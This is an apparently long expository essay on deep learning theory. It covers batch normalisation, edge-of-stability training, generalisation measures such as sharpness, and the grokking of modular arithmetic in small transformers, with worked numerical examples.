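Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the technique to address what they called internal covariate shift, the change in the distribution of a network's activations caused by changes in its weights during training. Each training step alters the earlier layers that supply a middle layer's inputs, so the middle layer has to keep readjusting as the mean and variance of those inputs change. If the network uses an S-shaped activation function, the inputs can also drift onto the flat parts of the curve, where the gradient almost vanishes and learning slows. Fixing the mean and variance of these inputs should remove much of the problem.

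With batch normalisation, a leading image classifier reached its original accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps, and a group of normalised networks beat the best published result on ImageNet. But any correct explanation of the technique would predict faster training, so the speed-up could not show that this one was right.

Other researchers nevertheless built on the explanation. For example, *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credited Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying an important problem and proposed another solution. According to *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt pointed out in 2018 that nobody had rigorously shown that the shift explained the technique's success.

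### Measuring the shift

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues trained VGG, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation. The normalised network trained much faster and reached 83% test accuracy, compared with 80% for the other. But plots of how a layer's inputs changed over training looked much the same for both networks.

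They then deliberately reintroduced the shift in a third network by adding random noise to the activations just after each normalisation. They drew a new non-zero mean and a new variance for the noise at every training step, so the distribution of each layer's inputs kept changing. By Ioffe and Szegedy's account, this should have cancelled most of the benefit of normalisation. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalised one and much better than the plain network, even though its activations were less stable than the plain network's.

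To check that the noise was strong enough to matter, Santurkar and colleagues added the same amount to the plain network, which then failed to train at all. Shifting inputs can evidently ruin training, so covariate shift may still be part of the explanation. Each normalisation may remove some of the disturbance that the previous layer's noise caused. Perhaps batch normalisation helps a network tolerate the shift, which would still differ from the original explanation that it works by reducing the shift.

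The original definition concerns distributions, whereas training depends on gradients. So Santurkar and colleagues also defined a second version of the shift:

shift at a layer = ‖G − G′‖

G is the gradient for the layer's weights on some batch, and G′ is the same gradient recomputed after all the earlier layers have taken their training step. The two are nearly equal if the earlier layers' changes don't disturb this one. Normalisation often moved them further apart, although it was expected to bring them closer together. The contrast was greatest in a 25-layer linear network, which has no activation functions, trained on all its data at once. Without normalisation, G and G′ were almost equal throughout training. With it, they were almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better.

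One could reasonably object that this second number doesn't measure what Ioffe and Szegedy meant, which is a question of construct validity. The size of the difference also depends on the size of the gradients, which normalisation changes. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also reported the angle between the two gradients, which doesn't depend on their size. The noise experiment doesn't use the second definition, so neither objection applies to it. A defender of Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation would therefore need a third definition of the shift, one that batch normalisation reduces and that predicts how well networks train.

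Other kinds of normalisation gave more evidence against the original account. Santurkar and colleagues divided the activations by other measures of their size, which does not control their variance. The resulting distributions shifted more than those of a network without normalisation, but the networks trained about as well as with batch normalisation.

### A smoother loss as the alternative

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation helps training by making the loss smoother. The gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current weights. If the slope changes abruptly nearby, a large step may lead to a much higher loss, so training needs small steps. On a smooth loss, the gradient stays accurate over a greater distance, so larger steps are safe.

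To measure this, they stopped at various points in training, moved the weights along the direction of the gradient, and recorded how the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed far more in the plain network, by close to two orders of magnitude. They also computed an "effective smoothness", the largest value of

change in the gradient / distance moved

over a range of distances, where a lower value means a smoother loss. They reported that it was consistently better with normalisation.

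Santurkar and colleagues proved theorems to support the idea that batch normalisation smooths the loss. One compares a network with a copy that has an added normalisation layer. It shows that the squared gradient with respect to the layer's inputs is at most γ²/σ² times its value in the original network, where γ is the layer's learned scale and σ is the standard deviation of the activation over the batch. The gradient is therefore smaller whenever γ is smaller than σ, and Santurkar and colleagues say that σ tends to be large in practice. But the theorem only covers two networks with the same weights. Their weights differ after some training, and the theorem doesn't establish which network will then have the smoother loss around its weights.

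*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* offers another explanation of why batch normalisation helps. Normalisation lets training optimise the length and direction of a layer's weight vector separately, which provably speeds up training in some simple problems. Weight normalisation, which separates length and direction without using batch statistics, has shown similar gains in experiments.

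### The textbook limit on curvature

The measurement that later cast doubt on the smoothness account came from research on a more basic question, which is how large a step training can take. Consider a loss with one weight x:

L(x) = ½λx²

The constant λ is the curvature, and a larger λ means a narrower valley. The gradient is λx. Gradient descent with step size η subtracts η times the gradient from the weight, so

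new x = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Each step multiplies the weight x by the same factor, so x approaches the minimum at 0 only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. For positive λ, this requires λ < 2/η.

With a step size of 0.1, the limit on the curvature is 20. If the curvature is 15, the factor is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and a weight that starts at 1 goes to −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125. It jumps across the valley at each step but gets closer to the bottom. If the curvature is 25, the factor is −1.5, and the weight goes to −1.5, 2.25 and −3.375, moving farther from the bottom at each step.

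A network has millions of weights, and the curvature of its loss varies with direction. The Hessian matrix, which contains all the second derivatives of the loss, describes these curvatures. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent behaves along each eigenvector of the Hessian as it does in the example, with the eigenvalue in place of λ, so a single eigenvalue above 2/η is enough to make training diverge. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

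The Hessian of a network with ten million weights has 100 trillion entries, so researchers don't write it out. They can instead calculate how the gradient changes for a small movement in a chosen direction, which is equivalent to multiplying the Hessian by that direction. The simplest method uses the result as the next direction and repeats. The direction gradually turns towards the one with the greatest curvature, and the factor by which each multiplication stretches it approaches the eigenvalue.

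Close to any point, a quadratic approximates a network's loss. Many proofs that gradient descent works therefore assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η along the training path, which guarantees that every step lowers the loss.

### Measuring sharpness during training

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues checked this assumption in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient from the whole training set. Hardly anyone trains networks this way, but it removes the randomness of mini-batches, so any irregularity in the loss must come from the gradient steps.

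One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness limit is 200. The sharpness rose during training, a tendency they call progressive sharpening, until it reached this limit. The weights then swung back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, further each time, as the quadratic formula predicts. After about 215 steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump.

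The loss soon started to fall again, whereas on a quadratic loss the swings would have kept growing. It went up and down from step to step but decreased over longer periods, and the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

Several further experiments make it very unlikely that the sharpness levelled off near 2/η in one run by coincidence. When the same network was trained with different step sizes, the sharpness levelled off at a different value each time, always near 2/η. In another run, the step size was reduced from 2/200 to 2/300 after the sharpness had settled at its limit of 200. The sharpness started rising at once and stopped near the new limit of 300. This intervention indicates that the step size had been holding the sharpness down.

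They also tried momentum, a variant of gradient descent in which each step keeps a fraction m of the previous one. The quadratic analysis then gives different limits for the two common versions:

Polyak momentum: (2 + 2m) / η

Nesterov momentum: (2 + 2m) / (η(1 + 2m))

For η = 0.01 and m = 0.9, these limits are 380 and about 136. In every case Cohen and colleagues tested, the sharpness rose to the limit for that version and stayed there. This is good evidence because the numbers were calculated from the theory in advance, much as Franklin knew from the equation for a helix what pattern to expect. Nobody had an equation for making such predictions about internal covariate shift.

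The pattern also appeared in convolutional networks, a small transformer trained on text, and three standard image networks, including a VGG network with batch normalisation. When the VGG network was trained with steps small enough to avoid instability, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay stable throughout, the step size would have to be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, it took 329 steps. That step size is stable only while sharpness is below 12.5, so nearly all of this faster training must have taken place at the edge of stability.

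Earlier researchers had seen parts of this pattern. Lei Wu and colleagues noticed in 2018 that networks trained by full-batch gradient descent end up with a sharpness close to 2/η. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues conjectured something like the full pattern in 2020 but ran no full-batch experiments.

### Which assumption failed

The assumption that the sharpness stays below 2/η during training failed, so there is no longer a guarantee that every step lowers the loss. Convergence proofs that rely on either the assumption or the guarantee don't apply to these networks at a practical step size.

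Cohen and colleagues also tested where the quadratic approximation stops being useful. At several points in training, they replaced the real loss with its quadratic approximation and continued training from there. Before the sharpness reached the limit, the two losses stayed close. Afterwards, the loss on the approximation grew very quickly while the real loss kept falling.

Standard advice is to set the step size to 1 divided by the current sharpness and update it as training proceeds, which is the safest choice if the sharpness is all one knows about the loss. On the small network, this did worse than fixing the step size at its initial value, even though the fixed step size often increased the loss. The rule shrinks the steps as the sharpness rises, and the added stability didn't make up for the lost speed.

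The pattern has exceptions. With the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, the sharpness often drops at the end of training, when the network is already confident about most examples. In wide or shallow networks, or on easy data, the sharpness may rise so little that a stable step size is practical. It rose less as Cohen and colleagues widened a network from 32 to 1,024 units per layer. This agrees with theory, which implies that the sharpness does not rise in a certain kind of infinitely wide network.

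They also don't claim that sharpness says anything about how well a network will perform on new data, which is a separate dispute.

### Smoothness, measured again

These results cast doubt on the idea that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. Normalised networks also trained at the edge of stability, although Cohen and colleagues sometimes had to measure the sharpness between one step and the next to detect this. If a network with normalisation and one without it train at the same step size η, and both have a sharpness of about 2/η, normalisation hasn't lowered the sharpness along the training path.

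However, Santurkar and colleagues had measured effective smoothness, which concerns only the direction of the step. On the one-weight quadratic, effective smoothness equals the curvature λ, so it can also be compared with the limit, 2/η. Cohen and colleagues trained a convolutional network with and without normalisation and measured effective smoothness over the distance of an actual step. In both networks it was near zero at first, jumped to 2/η when the instability began, and stayed there.

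Cohen and colleagues then re-examined the original evidence. In the 2018 plot for VGG, trained with a step size of 0.1, the effective smoothness stays around 20, or 2 divided by the step size, both with and without normalisation. The values for the normalised network fluctuate less, but they aren't lower. The 2018 results for the deep linear network did show a large difference, but Santurkar and colleagues had measured the gradient's change over a distance 30 times the training step. Cohen and colleagues reproduced the difference at that distance and found that it disappeared when they used the real step.

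I find this criticism convincing as far as full-batch training is concerned.

The answer depends on the distance, and the loss at 30 times the step doesn't affect a step that never goes that far. If the loss of a normalised network stays smooth further out, that could still explain why such networks tolerate larger steps, as Cohen and colleagues suggest. But the normalised network also trained faster at every step size they tried, and neither covariate shift nor smoothness along the path accounts for that.

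### Why the swings don't ruin training

The 2021 experiments didn't explain why training survives the instability. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) supplied a mechanism by including the third-order terms of the loss, which describe how the curvature itself changes from place to place. The simplest illustration has two weights:

L(x, y) = ½yx²

Here y is the curvature of the valley in the x direction, and it is also a weight that training can change. The gradient with respect to y is ½x². This is positive whether x is positive or negative, so every swing in x, to either side, pushes y down. With a step size of 0.1 the limit is again 20. Starting from x = 1 and y = 25, gradient descent gives:

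| Step | x | Curvature y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | −3.3 | 24.6 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 20.5 |
| 7 | −9.2 | 16.7 |
| 9 | −1.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10.4 |

At first x grows by about half at each step and y hardly changes. By step 6 the swings are so large that they reduce y quickly. Once y is below 20, the swings die out. In a real network, progressive sharpening then raises the sharpness again and the cycle repeats.

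The toy example ends with a curvature of about 10, far below the limit of 2/η, whereas real networks finish just under it. Many other well-understood loss functions also end too far below the limit. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function on which training does finish near 2/η, and proves why this happens for starting points within a large region.

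### Following the average path

Predicting each swing in a real network is difficult, particularly when several directions are unstable at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, predict the average path instead. With one unstable direction, the swings to either side cancel out on average, except for their effect on the sharpness S. That leaves a smooth curve, the central flow, along which the weights w move at the rate

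−η(∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w))

Here ∇ denotes a gradient, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The first term lowers the loss and the second lowers the sharpness. Finding σ² doesn't require measuring it from the training run, because at the edge of stability it must equal the value that keeps the sharpness at 2/η.

The equation also explains how the loss can rise from one step to the next and still fall in the long run. The observed loss is the loss on the central flow, which decreases steadily, plus an extra amount due to the swings.

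Cohen and colleagues derived the flow informally, so the evidence for it comes from testing its predictions. They found that it closely matched the long-term path of training in several practical kinds of network. Gradient flow, the path gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps, departs from that path once the instability begins.

The central flow method also applies to RMSProp, an adaptive optimiser that takes smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients have been large. (Adam, a very common optimiser, is roughly RMSProp with momentum.) RMSProp also oscillates, and analysing its central flow reveals two effects that are hard to see in the optimiser's formula. RMSProp adjusts its step sizes to the local curvature, and it moves towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. The second effect can make training faster, so the regularising effect of the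 oscillations is part of why RMSProp works.

### Random batches and open problems

Nearly all practical training uses mini-batches, for which the rule is less exact. In the 2021 experiments, the sharpness still rose to about 2/η when the batches were large. With smaller batches it stayed lower and didn't always settle at a fixed value. In one run with batches of 8, it fell during most of training.

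Mini-batch training may still have something like an edge of stability, with a different quantity in place of sharpness. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with a step size of 0.01 and batches of 32, and regularly estimated how one more step would change the loss, averaged over the possible batches. The step would sometimes have raised the loss and sometimes lowered it. Halving the step size or doubling the batch size would consistently have lowered the loss, while doubling the step size or halving the batch size would consistently have raised it. As a control, they trained with each of these four settings from the start, and every run also reached a region where its own steps sometimes raised the loss and sometimes lowered it. The experiment used a single small network, and a central flow for mini-batch training was still an open problem when the central flow method appeared.

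Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, treat the edge of stability as one of the best examples of a simple law in deep learning. They compare such laws to those of Kepler and Boyle, which people found by measurement and explained only later. They expect a "learning mechanics" to develop, a mathematical theory that predicts overall quantities such as loss and sharpness rather than individual weights. One reason they give is that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training, which leaves complexity as the obstacle. They also warn that most such quantities follow no simple law, and concede that theory plays little part in everyday practice. Jeremy Cohen, a co-author, is also first author of both the 2021 and the central-flow papers, so this isn't an outside verdict on that research.

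On their account, researchers now understand fairly well why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, though mathematical work continues, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026). Mathematicians have proved that progressive sharpening, the continued rise in sharpness during training, occurs in deep linear networks, but nobody has a quantitative explanation of why it happens in realistic networks.

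## Why large networks generalise

In practice, a network needs to generalise, meaning perform well on data outside its training set. A low training loss doesn't show that it will, because the network may have memorised the answers. The classical explanation of generalisation is that a model too simple to fit arbitrary labels can fit the real ones only by finding a pattern in them, and that pattern will probably hold for new data. This doesn't explain why large neural networks, which can fit almost any labels, also generalise well.

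### Networks that can memorise noise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much networks can memorise. They gave each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 a random label from its ten classes, then trained several standard networks with the same settings they had used for the correct labels. Since the random labels had nothing to do with the images, no network could be expected to exceed 10% accuracy on new images.

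| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised nearly all the random labels, and training took only modestly longer. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels.

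The random labels are a control, much like the random parts of speech that Hewitt and Liang assigned to words. The two Inception networks have the same architecture, size and training method, but the gap between training and test accuracy is about 14 points with real labels and 90 points with random ones. An explanation based only on what the networks share can't account for this difference, which rules out several classical explanations. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a family of models can fit random labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. For these networks it must be close to 1, and at that value the theory gives no guarantee about new data.

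Another common explanation was regularisation, the use of techniques that discourage memorising. The Inception network classified 89.05% of new images correctly when trained with two such techniques, random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and 85.75% when trained without them. Regularisation therefore helps, but most of the network's ability to generalise doesn't depend on it.

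Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, and every network in the table has far more.

### Measuring bias and variance

Textbook statistics gave a further reason to expect large networks to do badly. Imagine training the same kind of network on many different training sets. Its expected squared error on a new example is then

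expected error = bias² + variance

The bias is the difference between the correct output and the networks' average output. The variance is the average squared distance of the individual outputs from that average. Suppose the correct output is 1, and half of all training sets produce a network that outputs 0.6 and the other half produce one that outputs 0.8. The average is 0.7, so the squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.1² = 0.01. Their sum, 0.10, equals the average of the two squared errors, 0.16 and 0.04.

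According to textbooks, a larger model has lower bias, because it can fit more complicated patterns, and higher variance, because it also fits chance patterns in its training set. Total error should therefore fall and then rise as models grow. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) traces this claim for neural networks to a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues, whose experiments seemed to support it. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, argues that the evidence was never strong. Test error alone can't show whether variance rises with model size, because it combines bias and variance.

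Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured the terms separately. (Jacob Steinhardt was one of the group.) They split the CIFAR-10 training images at random into two halves, trained a network on each half, and compared the outputs a and b on test images:

estimated variance = ½‖a − b‖²

In the example above, two randomly chosen networks differ half of the time, which gives an estimate of ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. They agree the other half of the time, which gives 0. The average is 0.01, the true variance. Subtracting the variance from the total error gives the squared bias. Yang and colleagues did the split three times, so they trained six networks at each width, from an eighth of the standard width to four times it.

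As the networks became wider, the bias fell steadily, as the textbooks predicted, but the variance rose and then fell. The same pattern appeared with other architectures, datasets and loss functions. Because the variance was small compared with the bias, the total error went down, as people usually find when they train larger networks.

The result also accounts for double descent, the pattern in which the test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, had proposed this curve as a replacement for the textbook one, but in modern networks it often appeared only when researchers deliberately corrupted some of the training labels. These invented numbers show why corruption might matter:

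| Width | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Total error if the variance triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

With the smaller variance, the total error falls steadily as width increases. When the variance is tripled, its peak raises the total error at width 8 before the error falls again. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by replacing some of the training labels with random ones, which increased the variance and produced double descent.

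They did not explain why the variance falls in wide networks. For a simplified linear network, they proved that it peaks when there are about half as many hidden units as inputs, and they conjectured that regularisation brings it down in wider networks. The measurement made useful progress by replacing a confusing set of error curves with one narrower question, but it doesn't explain why large networks generalise.

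### Ranking thousands of networks

Zhang and colleagues suggested that the training method might favour solutions that generalise. In linear models, for instance, standard training finds a solution with small weights among the many that fit the data. Researchers have proposed dozens of quantities that might identify which solutions generalise in neural networks, including several versions of sharpness. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 of them.

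*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* varied seven hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training: batch size, learning rate (the step size), depth, width, dropout, weight decay and the optimiser. It used three values of each and trained a network on CIFAR-10 with all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Five repetitions and a second dataset, of photographed house numbers, brought the total above 10,000 networks. Training stopped when a network's loss reached 0.01. With a fixed number of steps instead, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in generalisation.

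For each network they recorded the generalisation gap, which is the test error minus the training error. A good measure should rank the networks in the same order as the gap does. Kendall's τ scores this by considering every pair of networks:

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

Suppose a measure has the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four networks whose gaps are 10, 14, 12 and 20 points. It orders five of the six pairs of networks correctly and reverses the second and third networks, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and an unrelated measure about 0.

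A measure can get a fairly high τ for a trivial reason. In these experiments, a measure that depended only on a network's depth and was otherwise random would have scored 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a controlled score. They calculated τ within groups of three networks that differed in a single hyperparameter, then averaged over the groups and over the seven hyperparameters. The measure based on depth gets only 0.11 on the controlled score.

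| Measure | τ over all networks | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Variance of the gradient at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| *For comparison: the true gap plus random noise* | 0.714 | 0.487 |

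The best measure was a version of sharpness that measures how much the weights can change, in proportion to their size, before training error reaches 10%. It beat the true generalisation gap with noise of about two percentage points added on the controlled score. The path norm, which adds up the products of squared weights along every route from input to output, also did fairly well.

Three of the measures were related to the generalisation gap in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Networks with more weights had smaller gaps, contrary to the textbook expectation. So did networks whose weights had moved further from their starting values, which contradicts theories that solutions near the start generalise better. The spectral bound, which multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input (the layer's spectral norm), performed worst. It comes from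 a theorem that puts an upper limit on the gap. The theorem is correct, but the limit is so far above the actual gaps that it gives no information about their order. Dropout may partly explain the reversal, since it tends to reduce the gap while increasing such norms.

### Failures that averages hide

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to averaging a measure's errors across different changes to a network. A measure that correctly predicts the effects of nine changes but is always wrong about a tenth has an average error of only 10%. It is still false as a theory of generalisation, and the average doesn't show where it fails.

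They took pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as a depth of two layers or three, and trained ten networks with each setting. They then counted how often each measure wrongly predicted which network would have the larger gap, and scored it by its worst result on any pair. Across 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures had at least one pair of settings for which it was wrong every time.

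They also found that much of the apparent evidence was noise. Of 4,000 pairs of settings that differed in width, only 328 had gaps that differed by more than chance variation between training runs. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered out the other pairs, so part of their score for width reflects how well the measures ranked random differences.

A worst-case standard is severe because one odd pair of settings among thousands is enough for a measure to fail. Even Boyle's law would fail such a test if it included very high pressures. Simon and colleagues prefer theories that predict the average case accurately, with a clear account of where they fail. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory may have a limited range, and they use its failures to find that range. For example, most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but none reliably predicted the effect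 of changing depth or width.

Sharpness best predicted the effect of the learning rate in the first study, but measures based on the size of the weights did so in the second. The two sets of networks differed in several ways; for example, most of those in the first study used dropout. How well a measure predicts evidently depends a good deal on which networks the researchers trained.

### Sharpness in larger networks

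Sharpness was the most promising candidate in the 2019 study, but its ordinary definition has a known flaw. For example, a network with two weights u and v, output uvx and loss ½(uv − 1)² fits perfectly whenever uv = 1, and all such weights give the same outputs. The largest curvature of the loss at such a point is u² + v², which is 2 when both weights are 1 but 100.01 when u = 10 and v = 0.1. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that in larger networks, too, rescaling the weights can change the curvature at will without changing what the network computes. Adaptive sharpness avoids this by measuring each change to a weight as a proportion of that weight, and it gives 2 in both cases above.

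In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more recent networks. Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. They also examined 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On one test, the copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, but their correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

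The researchers went back to CIFAR-10 and trained 200 networks of an older type to check whether the size of the networks or the data was responsible. Sharpness predicted test error well among networks trained with the same image augmentation. But across all 200, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another.

Sharpness did correlate with the learning rate. This fits the edge-of-stability experiments, in which the step size determined where the sharpness settled. It also explains why the correlation between sharpness and generalisation changes sign. When researchers train an image network from scratch, a high learning rate often improves generalisation and also leads to flatter solutions, so flatness correlates with better generalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied 72 networks that other researchers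 had adapted from CLIP, a model already trained on a very large set of captioned images. During this adaptation, a high learning rate damages what the model has already learned, and the flatter networks did worse on sketches and other unusual pictures.

A better definition of sharpness would probably not solve the problem, because the right measure depends on the data. In a network simple enough to analyse exactly, one version of sharpness suited problems in which only a few inputs matter, and another suited problems in which many do.

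### From correlation to cause

Studies of this design are much better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them. If a theory implies that networks with a smaller spectral bound should generalise better, and thousands of networks show the reverse, the theory doesn't explain their generalisation. But a high correlation may arise because a third factor, such as the learning rate, affects both the measure and the generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore checked whether each measure still carried information about the gap once they had fixed any two hyperparameters. Their version of sharpness did best on this test too, but the test can't exclude a common cause that they didn't vary.

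Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found further failures by changing one training setting at a time in a way that barely affected the test error. Switching the optimiser reduced the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1 and changed how the norm responded to more training data. A measure derived from PAC-Bayes theory, which combines the size of the weights with their sensitivity to random changes, was steadier, but it had almost the same value for networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, although the three differ greatly in difficulty.

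The quantity that did track difficulty is an estimate of how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training data. It doesn't measure the trained network, and Zhang and Louis acknowledge that it can't show how the choice of training method affects generalisation. Louis helped to develop the quantity, so independent tests would be valuable.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) introduces a new measure of sharpness and reports that it correlates more strongly with the generalisation gap than earlier measures do. But its formula has an adjustable parameter, and the reported results use whichever value gave the highest correlation, which favours the new measure in the comparison.

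Intervening on sharpness is a more direct test of whether flatness helps networks generalise. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network towards weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. It typically improves accuracy, which many researchers have taken as evidence that flatness helps. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that networks trained with this method, weight decay or data augmentation often end up in sharper minima than networks trained without them, and can still generalise better. The method may therefore improve accuracy for some reason other than flatness.

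A 2025 experiment by Ting Han and colleagues suggests, by contrast, that flatness does contribute to generalisation. According to *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026), they studied networks that generalise only long after fitting their training data. At about the time these networks generalise, the solution becomes flatter and the activations for each class cluster tightly together. Pushing networks away from flat solutions delayed generalisation considerably, while manipulating the clustering did not. This is better evidence of a causal role for flatness than a correlation across any number of networks. It is not conclusive, because adding a penalty to training can make the optimisation itself harder, as Jiang and colleagues had warned, and that could also delay generalisation.

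## Sudden generalisation in small networks

Some networks generalise only long after they have fitted their training data, an effect called grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers, the type of network used for language models, to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. Each entry has the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is an operation such as division modulo 97, which works only with the remainders left after dividing by 97. Every number is a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

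A network trained on half the table for this operation fitted nearly all its training examples in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. Networks took longer to generalise when they had less training data. On another operation, when the networks had about a quarter of the table for training, removing 1% of the training data increased the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50%.

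The accuracy curve alone can't show whether the network itself changes suddenly when its accuracy does. Beren Millidge suggested in 2022 that training might wander at random among the many sets of weights that fit the training data until it comes across one that also works on unseen examples. In that case, measurements inside the network should show little progress before the jump. Alternatively, a general method might develop gradually during the long period before the jump without yet affecting the answers.

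### Addition on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) looked for progress towards sudden generalisation by first working out how a trained network computes its answers. Their main network was a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay, and began to answer the remaining pairs correctly after about 10,000 steps.

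The network had learned a method that resembles adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Each hour corresponds to 30°, so 10 becomes an angle of 300° and 3 becomes an angle of 90°. Adding the angles gives 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, or 1 o'clock.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't simply add the angles. It uses two identities from school trigonometry:

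cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 10 and 3, the cosines are 0.5 and 0 and the sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which are the values for 30°. The network then gives every possible answer c, with angle C, a score:

score = cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

The score is 1 for the correct answer, 0.87 for the hours on either side of it, and −1 for the hour opposite.

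With all 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers would have almost equal scores. The network separates them by using several circles at once. On a circle of frequency k, each number is k/113 of a full turn from the one before. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, nearly as much as the correct one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. Only the correct answer scores 1 on every circle, so it has the highest total.

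### Four lines of evidence

The first evidence was periodic structure in the weights. The network has a learned list of values, called an embedding, for each of the 113 numbers. A Fourier transform expresses how these values vary from number to number as a sum of waves. Arbitrary values would use all 56 possible frequencies, but the embeddings used only six, and later parts of the network used five of those. The activations were also periodic.

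Nanda and colleagues then examined the weights that turn the last layer's activations into scores. They could reproduce these weights almost exactly with ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The activations along each direction followed cos(A + B) or sin(A + B), as the identities predict, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained.

The trigonometric identities multiply one sine or cosine by another. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from such products at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

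These three results show that the right quantities are present in the network, and the researchers used ablations to test whether the network uses them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. As a control, the researchers removed everything except the five frequencies, which lowered the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give.

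Four more networks, which differed from the first only in their random starting weights, used the same method with different frequencies. By Regnault's test, the method is a property of this kind of network and training, but the frequencies vary by chance from run to run.

### Restricted and excluded loss

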